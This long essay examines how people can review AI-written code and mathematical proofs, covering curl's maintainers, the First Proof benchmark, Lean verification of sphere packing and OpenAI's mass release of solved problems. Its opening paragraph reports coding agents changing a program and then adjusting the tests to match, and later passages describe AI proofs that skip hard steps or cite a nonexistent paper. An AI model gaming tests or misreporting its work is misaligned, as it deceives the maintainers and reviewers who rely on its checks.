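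Agents can also change the tests. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani warns that an agent may alter a program's behaviour and then adjust the test to match, and advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. Projects often do the opposite. In the data from Agarwal and colleagues, projects that merged some changes without review merged 69% of agents' changes to tests that way, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. A project that relies on tests instead of reading code has very little protection against errors if it stops reading the tests too. Machine-checked proofs can cover every possible input, but somebody must still state correctly what the program should do.

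A staged release gives a new version to a few users before everyone else gets it. curl publishes release candidates for this purpose, and Stenberg asks people to try them in their own work. This catches faults that appear in normal use, including many that no test anticipated. It is poor at finding security flaws, because volunteers do not usually connect to a malicious server. Stenberg points out that the bugs AI finds in curl tend to be ones that no user has ever run into.

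Several studies have found that projects merge large agent changes less often, and Osmani recommends telling agents to divide their work into pieces small enough for a person to read. But splitting the OCaml change into 65 pull requests of 200 lines would not have reduced the 33 hours needed to read it, and somebody would still have had to check that the pieces made sense together. Splitting a change saves reading time when the project can reject a bad design after the first piece, or when it needs only some of the pieces.

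Maintainers have always relied on trust as well. A 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, cited in *Merged, Not Measured*, found that a contributor's history and social ties with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. Relying on trust made sense when writing code required understanding it. Stenberg now suspects that some contributors to curl don't understand the code their agents produce, because they answer questions by pasting in long AI-generated explanations. A good record may therefore show that someone uses good tools, which is useful to know, but it doesn't mean they could repair the code themselves.

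Trusting unread code seems safest when the person submitting it has planned it in advance and will suffer from any mistakes. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer working alone, who submits about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans for the agents and has an automated system check the results before they are merged. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for Chen but would be dangerous for a team whose old and complicated software has many users. He would only glance at a minor configuration change, but would have at least one person who knows the system read anything that handles payments. The weak point of this approach is that a project has to recognise a risky change before anyone has read it closely.

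Such rules are hardest on newcomers. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, who has long helped outside contributors get their changes into the machine-learning library PyTorch, suggests giving each newcomer one chance at a maintainer's attention. After that, they would have to show they are worth it in some way that takes more effort. If a change is good in spirit but needs routine corrections, ezyang would take it over and have an agent finish it instead of waiting for the author. That saves time, but the contributor learns less.

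curl still has a person approve every change, with AI reviewers as an additional check. By late November it had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and five of the newcomers had contributed at least ten changes each. Many had help from AI, and the policy of reporting minor flaws in public had given them more problems to work on. Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing their pull requests, which he considers worthwhile because some of these contributors may stay. Those who do could eventually review other people's changes, but only if the current maintainers find the time to teach them.

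## Does checking proofs by computer remove the burden of reading them?

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians learned how hard it is to check AI-written proofs by hand. Their paper, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), contains ten questions from their unpublished research, most of them lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem). They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week so that anyone could try the questions with an AI system first.

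OpenAI and Google both posted answers to all ten problems. About five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's seemed correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Between them, the two companies solved as many as eight, at least in part. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The organisers had no funding and no formal grading, only a message board. They soon found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", in the words of the Harvard Math Department.

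The team's notes on its own tests of two public models describe errors that made checking slow. Mohammed Abouzaid had asked whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces can always be smoothed. One answer smoothed the surface correctly near each corner, then claimed that the edges and corners could sit in regions that do not overlap. That is impossible because every edge ends at a corner, but Abouzaid found the false claim only after a careful reading. Paul Nelson had asked for one function that works for a whole family of cases. Some attempts built a different function for each case, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. One answer to Andrew Blumberg's question credited the result to a paper that does not exist.

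The best answer to Tamara Kolda's question was correct and more efficient than her own. But its main idea came from an existing paper that the model did not cite, and Kolda had to search for the source.

The team recruited referees for the next two rounds. In June, 30 experts graded 39 solutions from four AI systems, with at least two referees for each solution. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten new problems received at least one passing solution. Referees often found that an answer worked out the routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest one, on the grounds that it followed from "standard arguments". In October, the best of five systems solved nine of ten problems, according to First Proof (2026), and 30 experts again met to grade the answers.

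Both meetings lasted two days. If every referee worked throughout, each round took 60 days of expert time, or about 1.5 days per solution in June and at least 1.2 days in October. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in October, seven of them correct, cost $36 to generate. The systems had improved a great deal since June, but the referees saved little time because they have to read a correct proof to the end.

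An author can't skip steps in a formal proof by appealing to "standard arguments", because every step must be written in a form that a computer can check. None of the three rounds required a formal proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems and prove them. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first defines a whole number n as even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k. The author then states the theorem that for all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, a + b is even.

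In Lean, a proof that two even numbers have an even sum is a small program, called a proof term. Its input is two numbers, a and b, with evidence that each is even. This evidence is a number r with a proof that a = r + r, and a number s with a proof that b = s + s. The program must return the same kind of evidence for a + b. It returns the number r + s, with a proof that uses the basic laws of addition to turn (r + r) + (s + s) into (r + s) + (r + s).

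Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every part of the proof term follows the rules of Lean's logic and that the whole term proves exactly the stated theorem. If the author had offered r instead of r + s, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because nothing shows that r + r equals a + b.

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They give Lean commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation, and these build the term. A tactic may contain a bug, and an AI system choosing tactics may guess wildly, but the kernel checks the finished term and rejects any false step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses of language models because if a model hallucinates, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

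### What the check leaves to people

A successful check guarantees that the statement follows from the definitions and Lean's axioms, the facts it accepts without proof, as long as the kernel, the small program that checks proofs, works correctly. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. But all Lean users rely on the same kernel, so examining it helps them trust every theorem it checks, and readers who still have doubts can also run independent checkers.

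A reader needs to check which axioms a proof uses, because an author could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Authors can also write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any "sorry", so a reader can rule out both problems in seconds.

Definitions and statements take more judgement. Suppose whoever wrote the theorem about even numbers mistyped the definition of "even", so that n is even if there is a k such that n = k. Every number is now even. The theorem still reads "if a is even and b is even, a + b is even", and Lean still accepts a proof of it, but the theorem is no longer about even numbers. This is a specification gap, a difference between the statement the computer has checked and the statement people meant.

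The Lean community (2026) discussed a real case in its online chat in February. A contributor had shared code with a definition named after the Fejér kernel identity, a formula from Fourier analysis. Formally, the definition stated only that "True" holds for every positive number y and every x, which anyone can prove immediately because it has no mathematical content. The formula was missing, and only the comments, which Lean ignores, referred to it. A reviewer replied that the code gave "the strong impression" of someone pasting a language model's output without understanding what it means to formalise a theorem.

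Anyone who opened that file could see the problem. Other gaps are harder to close, even for an expert who knows about them. For First Proof, Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a random process that jumps between states, whose long-run behaviour follows a certain formula. A standard recipe builds such a process for any formula by using the formula itself in the rules for jumping. Williams ruled this out as trivial, but the models' best attempts used it anyway. A natural Lean version of the question, "there is a process with this long-run behaviour", would have accepted their answer. Williams's extra condition is difficult to express in Lean because it concerns how someone describes the process, and Lean treats two descriptions of the same process as equal.

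On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper describes as normal for research at this level.

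### Sphere packing in 200,000 lines

The sphere-packing problem asks how densely equal balls can fill space without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that an arrangement called E8 is the densest possible in eight dimensions, and she later received a Fields Medal. In early 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, began translating the proof into Lean. Several other mathematicians joined them and wrote a detailed plan, or blueprint.

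Math, Inc., a company that builds an AI system called Gauss, contributed some proofs in November 2025 and then stopped replying. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive told Hariharan that Gauss had finished formalising the proof for dimension eight. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) write in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that this took Gauss five days. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a clean-up then cut it to 60,000. Gauss later formalised the related proof for 24 dimensions in two weeks.

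News coverage often gives the length as 200,000 lines, but sources differ on what the number covers. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* uses it for dimension 24 alone. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) gives it as the approximate total for both dimensions, down from a peak of 500,000. The company's version fits the other evidence better. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that dimension 24 took around 120,000 lines, and adding the 60,000 for dimension eight gives about 180,000.

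Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has far less to read. In dimension eight, the main theorem is that the sphere-packing constant, the highest density any packing can approach, equals the density of the E8 packing. Its statement takes up two lines of Lean. The definitions it relies on, such as those of a packing and its density, take up a couple of dozen more, and the reader also needs the definition of the E8 lattice and standard notions such as volume.

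Those few lines need careful reading, though. The code draws a ball around each centre with a radius of half the minimum distance between centres, so that neighbouring balls can touch but not overlap. If someone forgot to halve the distance, the balls would overlap and the E8 arrangement would fill all of eight-dimensional space. Its density would then be 1, the highest any arrangement can have, so the theorem would reduce to 1 equals 1, and Lean would accept a much easier proof. The mistake is easy to make. Hariharan and colleagues leave out the halving in their paper's written formula, although the Lean code beside it is right.

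People had written the definitions for dimension eight before Gauss started, which made its work easier to check. The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* reports that the project's maintainers confirmed that Gauss had not changed any definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked briefly for code that might interfere with how Lean processes a file, and a colleague ran lean4checker, which sends finished proofs through the kernel again. For dimension 24, Gauss had only the published paper to work from, so people also needed to carefully read any new definitions it wrote.

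The check also does not show that every step of Viazovska's original paper is right. The blueprint replaced part of her argument with a later proof by Seewoo Lee, and the team was still investigating how closely Gauss's code followed the blueprint. This does not affect the truth of the theorem, but it matters to anyone checking a particular paper for mistakes.

### Why correct code waits for Mathlib

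In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) calls the formalisation of Viazovska's theorem "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted the theorem. The participants had wanted to understand the proof better and to build definitions and lemmas that others could use. Such material would naturally go into Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, to which more than 600 people have contributed about two million lines since 2017. Reviewers read each addition before accepting it.

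Lean has already checked the proofs, so these reviewers mainly judge whether the code will be useful to others. Hariharan and colleagues list several problems with Gauss's code. It repeated the same patterns instead of turning them into reusable lemmas, and it introduced many small definitions without the supporting facts others would need to use them. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, which makes them slow to run and hard to repair. Gauss also proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2, and special cases of theorems that Mathlib already had in general form.

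Each of these faults would slow down later users. If Mathlib contained five versions of the same lemma, they would have to find all five and work out how they differ. A badly chosen definition is worse, because changing it later means repairing every theorem that depends on it.

At 400 lines an hour, reading the 200,000 lines would take 500 hours. Rewriting them takes longer. Hariharan and colleagues found it easier to generate the proof than to shorten it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. AI can do some of the tidying. Math, Inc. used Gauss itself to cut the whole project from 500,000 lines to 200,000. Even so, the maintainers judged the result not quite ready for their own repository, whose standards are lower than Mathlib's, and invited volunteers to help at weekly online sessions.

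Credit is another difficulty. Avigad reports that project leaders feared Math, Inc. would announce the work as finished, leaving nobody with a reason to improve the code. The company agreed to share the credit and help with the revision. Other companies may be less willing, and people rarely get much recognition for tidying somebody else's proof.

According to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, Mathlib's list of open pull requests keeps growing, partly because of AI coding tools, while its maintainers have limited time to review them. Sorting the requests helps a little. The Lean community's *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* groups requests that are easy or come from new contributors, and has a separate page for maintainers with little time.

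Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a more radical solution, a separate library called "merely true" that would take AI-generated results out of Mathlib's queue. This seems a sensible place for a correct theorem that nobody has time to polish. People could cite it or build on it, and someone could rewrite it for Mathlib if it became popular. But users would still need to know that each statement meant what its name suggested. If nobody reviewed the statements, the "Fejér kernel identity" could get in even though it asserts nothing.

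Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than six times the size of Mathlib, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The final statement is very easy to check because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. But reading the whole proof for reusable parts would take about 32,500 hours, or 16 years of full-time work.

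### 123 software libraries

Formal proof can also check programs, which matters to maintainers who face more AI-written code than they can read. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 225 working years to read them.

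The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of these test programs finish without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code) on every possible input under 64 MB. The guarantee applies within a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux.

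That is a strong guarantee, since attackers often break into systems through memory errors. But the proof doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call, so somebody has to read those programs to know how much the guarantee covers in a particular library. The serious flaw that curl's maintainers learned of in September appeared only when an application cleaned up in a particular order after a cancelled transfer. A proof about a test program that never did this would not have revealed the flaw.

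Someone also has to decide whether avoiding crashes is enough. An image reader that turned every photograph into a blank rectangle would still satisfy the proved property. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, so they don't run the machine code Claude verified.

This reading does not grow with the length of the proofs. Experts can examine the model of the computer and the definition of a crash once for all 239 cases, and then only the test programs have to be read individually. A maintainer could even let an agent rewrite part of a library and produce a new proof without reading either for memory errors, but would still have to check that the new code did what users wanted.

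### How much reading is left?

The table compares the length of each proof with what somebody must read to know what it establishes:

| Result | Lines of proof | What people still have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, 8 and 24 dimensions | about 200,000 | Two short theorems and the definitions behind them |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | One statement about whole numbers |
| 123 software libraries | 180 million | 239 starting points, the definition of a crash and the model of the computer |

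Formal checking removes nearly all the reading for people who only need to know whether a result is true. It removes much less for Mathlib's reviewers, who must decide what is worth keeping and in what form, and for anyone who wants to understand why a theorem holds.

Computer checking saves the most reading when the people who pose a problem also write its formal statement. If First Proof's organisers had written their ten questions in Lean, a computer could have checked 50 submitted proofs or 5,000, and the organisers would have had to get only ten statements right. Writing those statements would have taken considerable work, since several questions probably need definitions that Mathlib lacks, and the organisers might not have been able to formalise Williams's condition. Referees would still have had to judge the explanations and citations, which remained weak in October even when the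 mathematics was correct.

When a formal statement arrives together with its proof, as with OpenAI's 156 results, an expert has to compare the statement with the original problem. The amount of reading still grows with the number of results, though each may require reading a page or two instead of a whole proof.

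## What is left to judge when the proofs are correct?

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained 722 mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Despite a few early withdrawals and repairs, it is the clearest example in any field of AI producing good research in large quantities. Mathematicians now have hundreds of results worth reading, more than they can get through soon.

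### What OpenAI posted

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million Millennium Prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The company approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The members take no payment and cannot overrule a company's decisions.

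The manuscripts went into a public GitHub repository, not to a journal. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each cost $100 to $1,000. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 9% of them. It fully solved about 234 and settled special cases of another 100.

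Fewer than half of the results came with complete Lean proofs, though OpenAI promised to add more. The other results need a human referee in the meantime.

One 199-page manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. The model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a thin region near real part 1, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so a specialist can quickly check what Lean has verified.

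*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November. The earlier theorem about the zeta function had become a weak version of a known result after 45 days, when a conscientious reader might still have been working through it. The 199 pages are still worth studying only if their methods are useful for other problems, which Lean cannot determine.

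### Who has read the manuscripts?

Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs the day after their release. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had started on the released proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a result she had been trying to prove herself for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing.

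Lean had accepted the proof, but Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper used earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results, and its citations were often irrelevant. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central component of the proof achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

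Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI, collected signed responses in the first days in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that the zeta function result had seemed like "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory in that section. Henry Wilton cared about at least 13 of the problems and expected checking and digesting all their proofs to take months.

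First Proof's referees spent about 1.5 days on each solution in June. At that rate, 372 solutions would take one person 558 days, or about two and a half working years. Most First Proof questions were lemmas with short proofs, so longer proofs would probably take more time. The work also can't be spread across the whole profession, because few mathematicians can referee any particular result. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, recalls asking a specialist in an obscure branch of mathematics how many people could understand her work and being told "Maybe 20 or 30". When most of a field's open problems are solved at once, the same few dozen people have to read all the solutions.

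Wilton was also angry about how OpenAI had published them. The manuscripts named no authors, and the company had not submitted them to journals, which he thought made them harder for the community to digest. He called open problems a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, because they give a field long-term goals and a measure of progress. A new organisation, the Association for Human Mathematics, condemned the release because mathematicians had not asked for it.

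Aaronson wants AI companies to behave better but thinks that last objection is untenable. He argues that anyone may try to solve a published problem and that nobody could enforce a rule against using AI. András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to leave problems unsolved just to keep a familiar way of working. This seems right, though it leaves open who will do the explaining.

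### How many famous problems are left?

To measure AI results more broadly, djbinder ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most often mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The earlier total was at most 31, so the rate has risen at least about 70-fold.

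Counterexamples are often easier to absorb than general proofs, because a reader can inspect a single object and see that a conjecture fails. But they made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's release (78 of 372). Most of the new results therefore come with an argument that somebody may want to learn from.

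Counting mentions is a sensible way to avoid choosing problems after seeing which ones AI solved, but it measures fame and favours old problems with well-known names. A question that matters greatly to 20 specialists would never reach the list. The count also records when a problem was resolved, but not whether anyone has understood the solution.

### Understanding as the product

Tao's division of research into generation, verification and digestion explains why so many solved problems can leave mathematicians feeling behind. Proofs are now abundant, and Lean can check many of them, but people can still digest them only as fast as they learn. A clear explanation helps, but each reader still has to work through examples and find out where their intuition was wrong.

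*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that, after the October release, Tao suggested traditional mathematics had put too much weight on solving problems and too little on exposition. He also warned that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" the subject because they discourage people from looking for a more illuminating route.

In the 1970s, long before AI, the American mathematician William Thurston rapidly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians began leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was exhausting it. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston disagreed and attributed the departures partly to papers that were too hard for outsiders to learn from. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into giving others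 the background they needed. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that too many correct theorems from a single source can drive other mathematicians out of a field.

The essay was part of a debate about whether mathematicians should publish speculative results with clear labels. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), he held that mathematicians produce human understanding and that formal checking is not the main reason their work is reliable.

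David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, takes up Thurston's argument in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He considers Theorem 0.5 in one of his old preprints his second-best result, although its proof takes only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians later built on those definitions, and a 700-page book uses the language of those definitions. Bessis used one of them to solve a well-known problem, which brought him far more prestige than the definition had.

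On this account, a theorem is often a sign that somebody has found a good way of thinking, and mathematicians have rewarded theorems because they are easier to judge than the thinking behind them. AI produces theorems without passing on a way of thinking, so these theorems are no longer a sign that somebody has found one.

Bessis also describes how announcing a result can stop others from explaining it. He put what he regards as his best theorem on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote down a proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive to write it up. A repository of hundreds of solved problems could also remove the incentive to explain the results, even though the proofs are available.

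### DeMillo and Lipton's case against unread proofs

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. They concluded that long, unreadable computer verifications could never earn the same trust. DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to OpenAI's manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution. They make three objections, about specification, regress and utility.

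The first is the specification gap, which they illustrate with Euler's formula. Under this formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. That works for a cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers, partly by arguing over such exceptions.

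OpenAI's earlier release of ten results, in August, gives this objection some support. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) found that the formal statements took up only 0.26% of the Lean code but contained 218 definitions written for the release. A reader had to compare each definition with the usual meaning of the term. Four weeks after the release, people were still arguing about one result, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much an algebra built from a group reveals about the group.

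That dispute is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the critique, the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. But Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way, so Lean's check should have ruled out that problem. The other definitions still needed checking by an expert, and the whole development was described in the repository as "agent-reviewed".

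The second objection is that the proof checker itself has to be checked. In summer 2026, AI agents exposed several faults in Lean that let invalid proofs through, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. An independent checker called Nanoda missed the errors too. A second checker gives little protection if it misses the same errors as the first, and a single false theorem in a shared library could be used to prove anything.

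Human referees also make mistakes, and nobody can correct those mistakes all at once. When programmers fix a fault in Lean, computers can recheck every old proof with the repaired version without using any mathematician's time. Such faults justify some caution about a new certificate, but they are not a good reason to prefer unaided reading.

Their third objection would hold even if the definitions and the checker were perfect. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof is valuable because other people can use its techniques elsewhere, whereas a certificate records only whether the proof was verified. Mathematicians have often honoured second proofs for this reason. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg won acclaim for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others first proved it.

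This is their best argument, but they take it too far when they say that a manuscript a student can't learn anything from is effectively useless. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* judges the 1979 paper more fairly, finding it right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. In August, people argued about what a theorem said and whether its definitions were right, while a computer handled the millions of characters of proof.

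### What use is a theorem that nobody understands?

A true statement can guide research even if no one understands its proof. If the Unique Games Conjecture were proved, someone looking for a better approximation algorithm could use it to learn which searches are probably hopeless. A counterexample stops people from spending years trying to prove a false conjecture. Researchers have also proved many results by assuming a conjecture, and a proof of that conjecture removes the assumption from all of them.

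DeMillo and Lipton reply that a conditional theorem is valid as it stands, and that mathematicians do not go through the literature deleting the word "if". But an engineer or another mathematician who wants to rely on the conclusion needs to know whether the condition is true. Even then, the practical gain may be small. For example, the theorem about the zeta function removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, but the random versions were already fast.

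Other proofs can use a theorem before people have understood its proof. Four more manuscripts in the October collection cite the zeta function result. The solution to another famous problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Mathematics can therefore advance faster than people can read it, but without formal proofs an error in one manuscript could spread to several others.

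Knowing the answer may help people find a better proof. Moshkovitz still suspects that the Unique Games theorem has a more natural proof, based on a different construction. People may lose motivation, as Tao worries, or become curious again, as Moshkovitz did, probably depending on how much they care about the problem.

Mathematicians also understand some machine-made proofs quickly. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day of the announcement, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a shorter version that they had checked themselves, so they had presumably seen the proof beforehand. They also traced the proof's main ideas to earlier mathematicians.

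The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a more recent case. In early November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about a large amount of data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. Aaronson's blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that experts have gone through it and understood it.

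These two cases show that machine proofs are not inherently beyond people. But each involved a single famous result that experts were eager to read. People can understand a proof quickly when enough of the right experts work on it, which is much less likely for the 200th result in a list of 372.

### Choosing from a library of all proofs

Litt, who helped digest the unit distance result, has imagined a library that contains every proof. People would still have to choose what to read and explain it to one another.

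In principle, a program could build such a library by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and keeping those that Lean accepts as proofs. Given unlimited time, it would reach every theorem that Lean can prove. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of just 100 characters, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Most of the theorems would be as dull as 4 = 2 + 2, and the program would not identify the ones worth reading.

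OpenAI's model had a large advantage over that program because it started from some 4,000 problems that people already considered important. The October collection therefore depended on earlier human choices, as Wilton's complaint about using up a shared resource implies. If AI solves most of the famous problems, somebody will have to decide what to work on next.

In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), Mark Braverman of Princeton argues that mathematicians used to avoid most questions of value by rewarding whoever solved a hard problem. Now that machines can solve hard problems on demand, he argues, the community must decide openly which questions matter and what counts as good research. He considers this decision central to a mathematician's job.

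Braverman thinks mathematicians should change what they value, even if critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. If somebody invented alchemy, he argues, nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold the same day. A theorem's importance depends on human opinion, even though its truth does not, and few theorems have direct practical uses. AI may help people explore their options, but he thinks it cannot decide what matters to them.

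That last claim is hard to dispute, but a community that can choose its own goals may still fail to persuade anyone else to pay for them. Braverman answers that society needs people who can understand and govern the machines that do most of its intellectual work, and that this kind of judgement comes from years of doing mathematics. He counts only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians in the United States, so the cost is modest. His argument supports training many people in mathematics, but it less clearly supports doing as much research as before, unless research turns out to be the best training.

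### Which of the remaining tasks could AI do?

After a proof has passed its checks, somebody still has to judge its importance, explain it, connect it with other work and place it in a wider theory, though AI can already do parts of all four tasks.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance by combining language models' pairwise comparisons. The comparisons take into account how central a problem is to its field, how widely its solution would matter and how famous it is. OpenAI's release contained solutions to 90 of these 500 problems. ProofAtlas warns that the list is not an expert consensus. The models may also be repeating opinions in their training data, since mathematicians have written a great deal about famous problems. A better test would be to have models rank newly posed questions, then check years later which ones people found fruitful. Even a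 model that passed would only be predicting what interests people.

AI is further along at explanation. Moshkovitz used Astra to make sense of a paper she could hardly read without it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and find references. He also asks two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically himself because the models can share the same errors. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases. Nothing in the evidence suggests that AI will remain unable to write mathematics well, though readers will still need time to learn from what it writes.

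Models make surprising connections, but often don't point them out. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He called the solutions "deeply creative". But Moshkovitz's complaints about citations, and five mathematicians' work on the unit distance result, suggest that people still have to say where the ideas came from.

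Placing a result in a theory includes finding the right definitions, which Bessis considers the hardest part of his own best work. AI has not shown that it can do this well on its own. The August results relied on definitions made for each problem, which is a poor way to build a shared theory. But the Unique Games proof introduced a new kind of code that Moshkovitz found bizarre, so models can at least invent concepts. Mathematicians who count on being the only ones with good ideas may be wrong again, though it is too early to say whether others will want to use the concepts that models invent.

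Nobody can delegate their own understanding in the same way. If a model writes a perfect explanation and no one reads it, no one has learned the theorem. How much this matters depends on whether people want to keep directing and using mathematics themselves. Aaronson is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could do new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that some people might be happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI, and for them most of the digestion problem disappears.

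### Credit for explaining

If understanding is scarce, universities and journals should reward it, but mathematicians tend to do the opposite. According to Bessis, the profession's unwritten rules give no points for definitions and negative points for exposition. He quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds".

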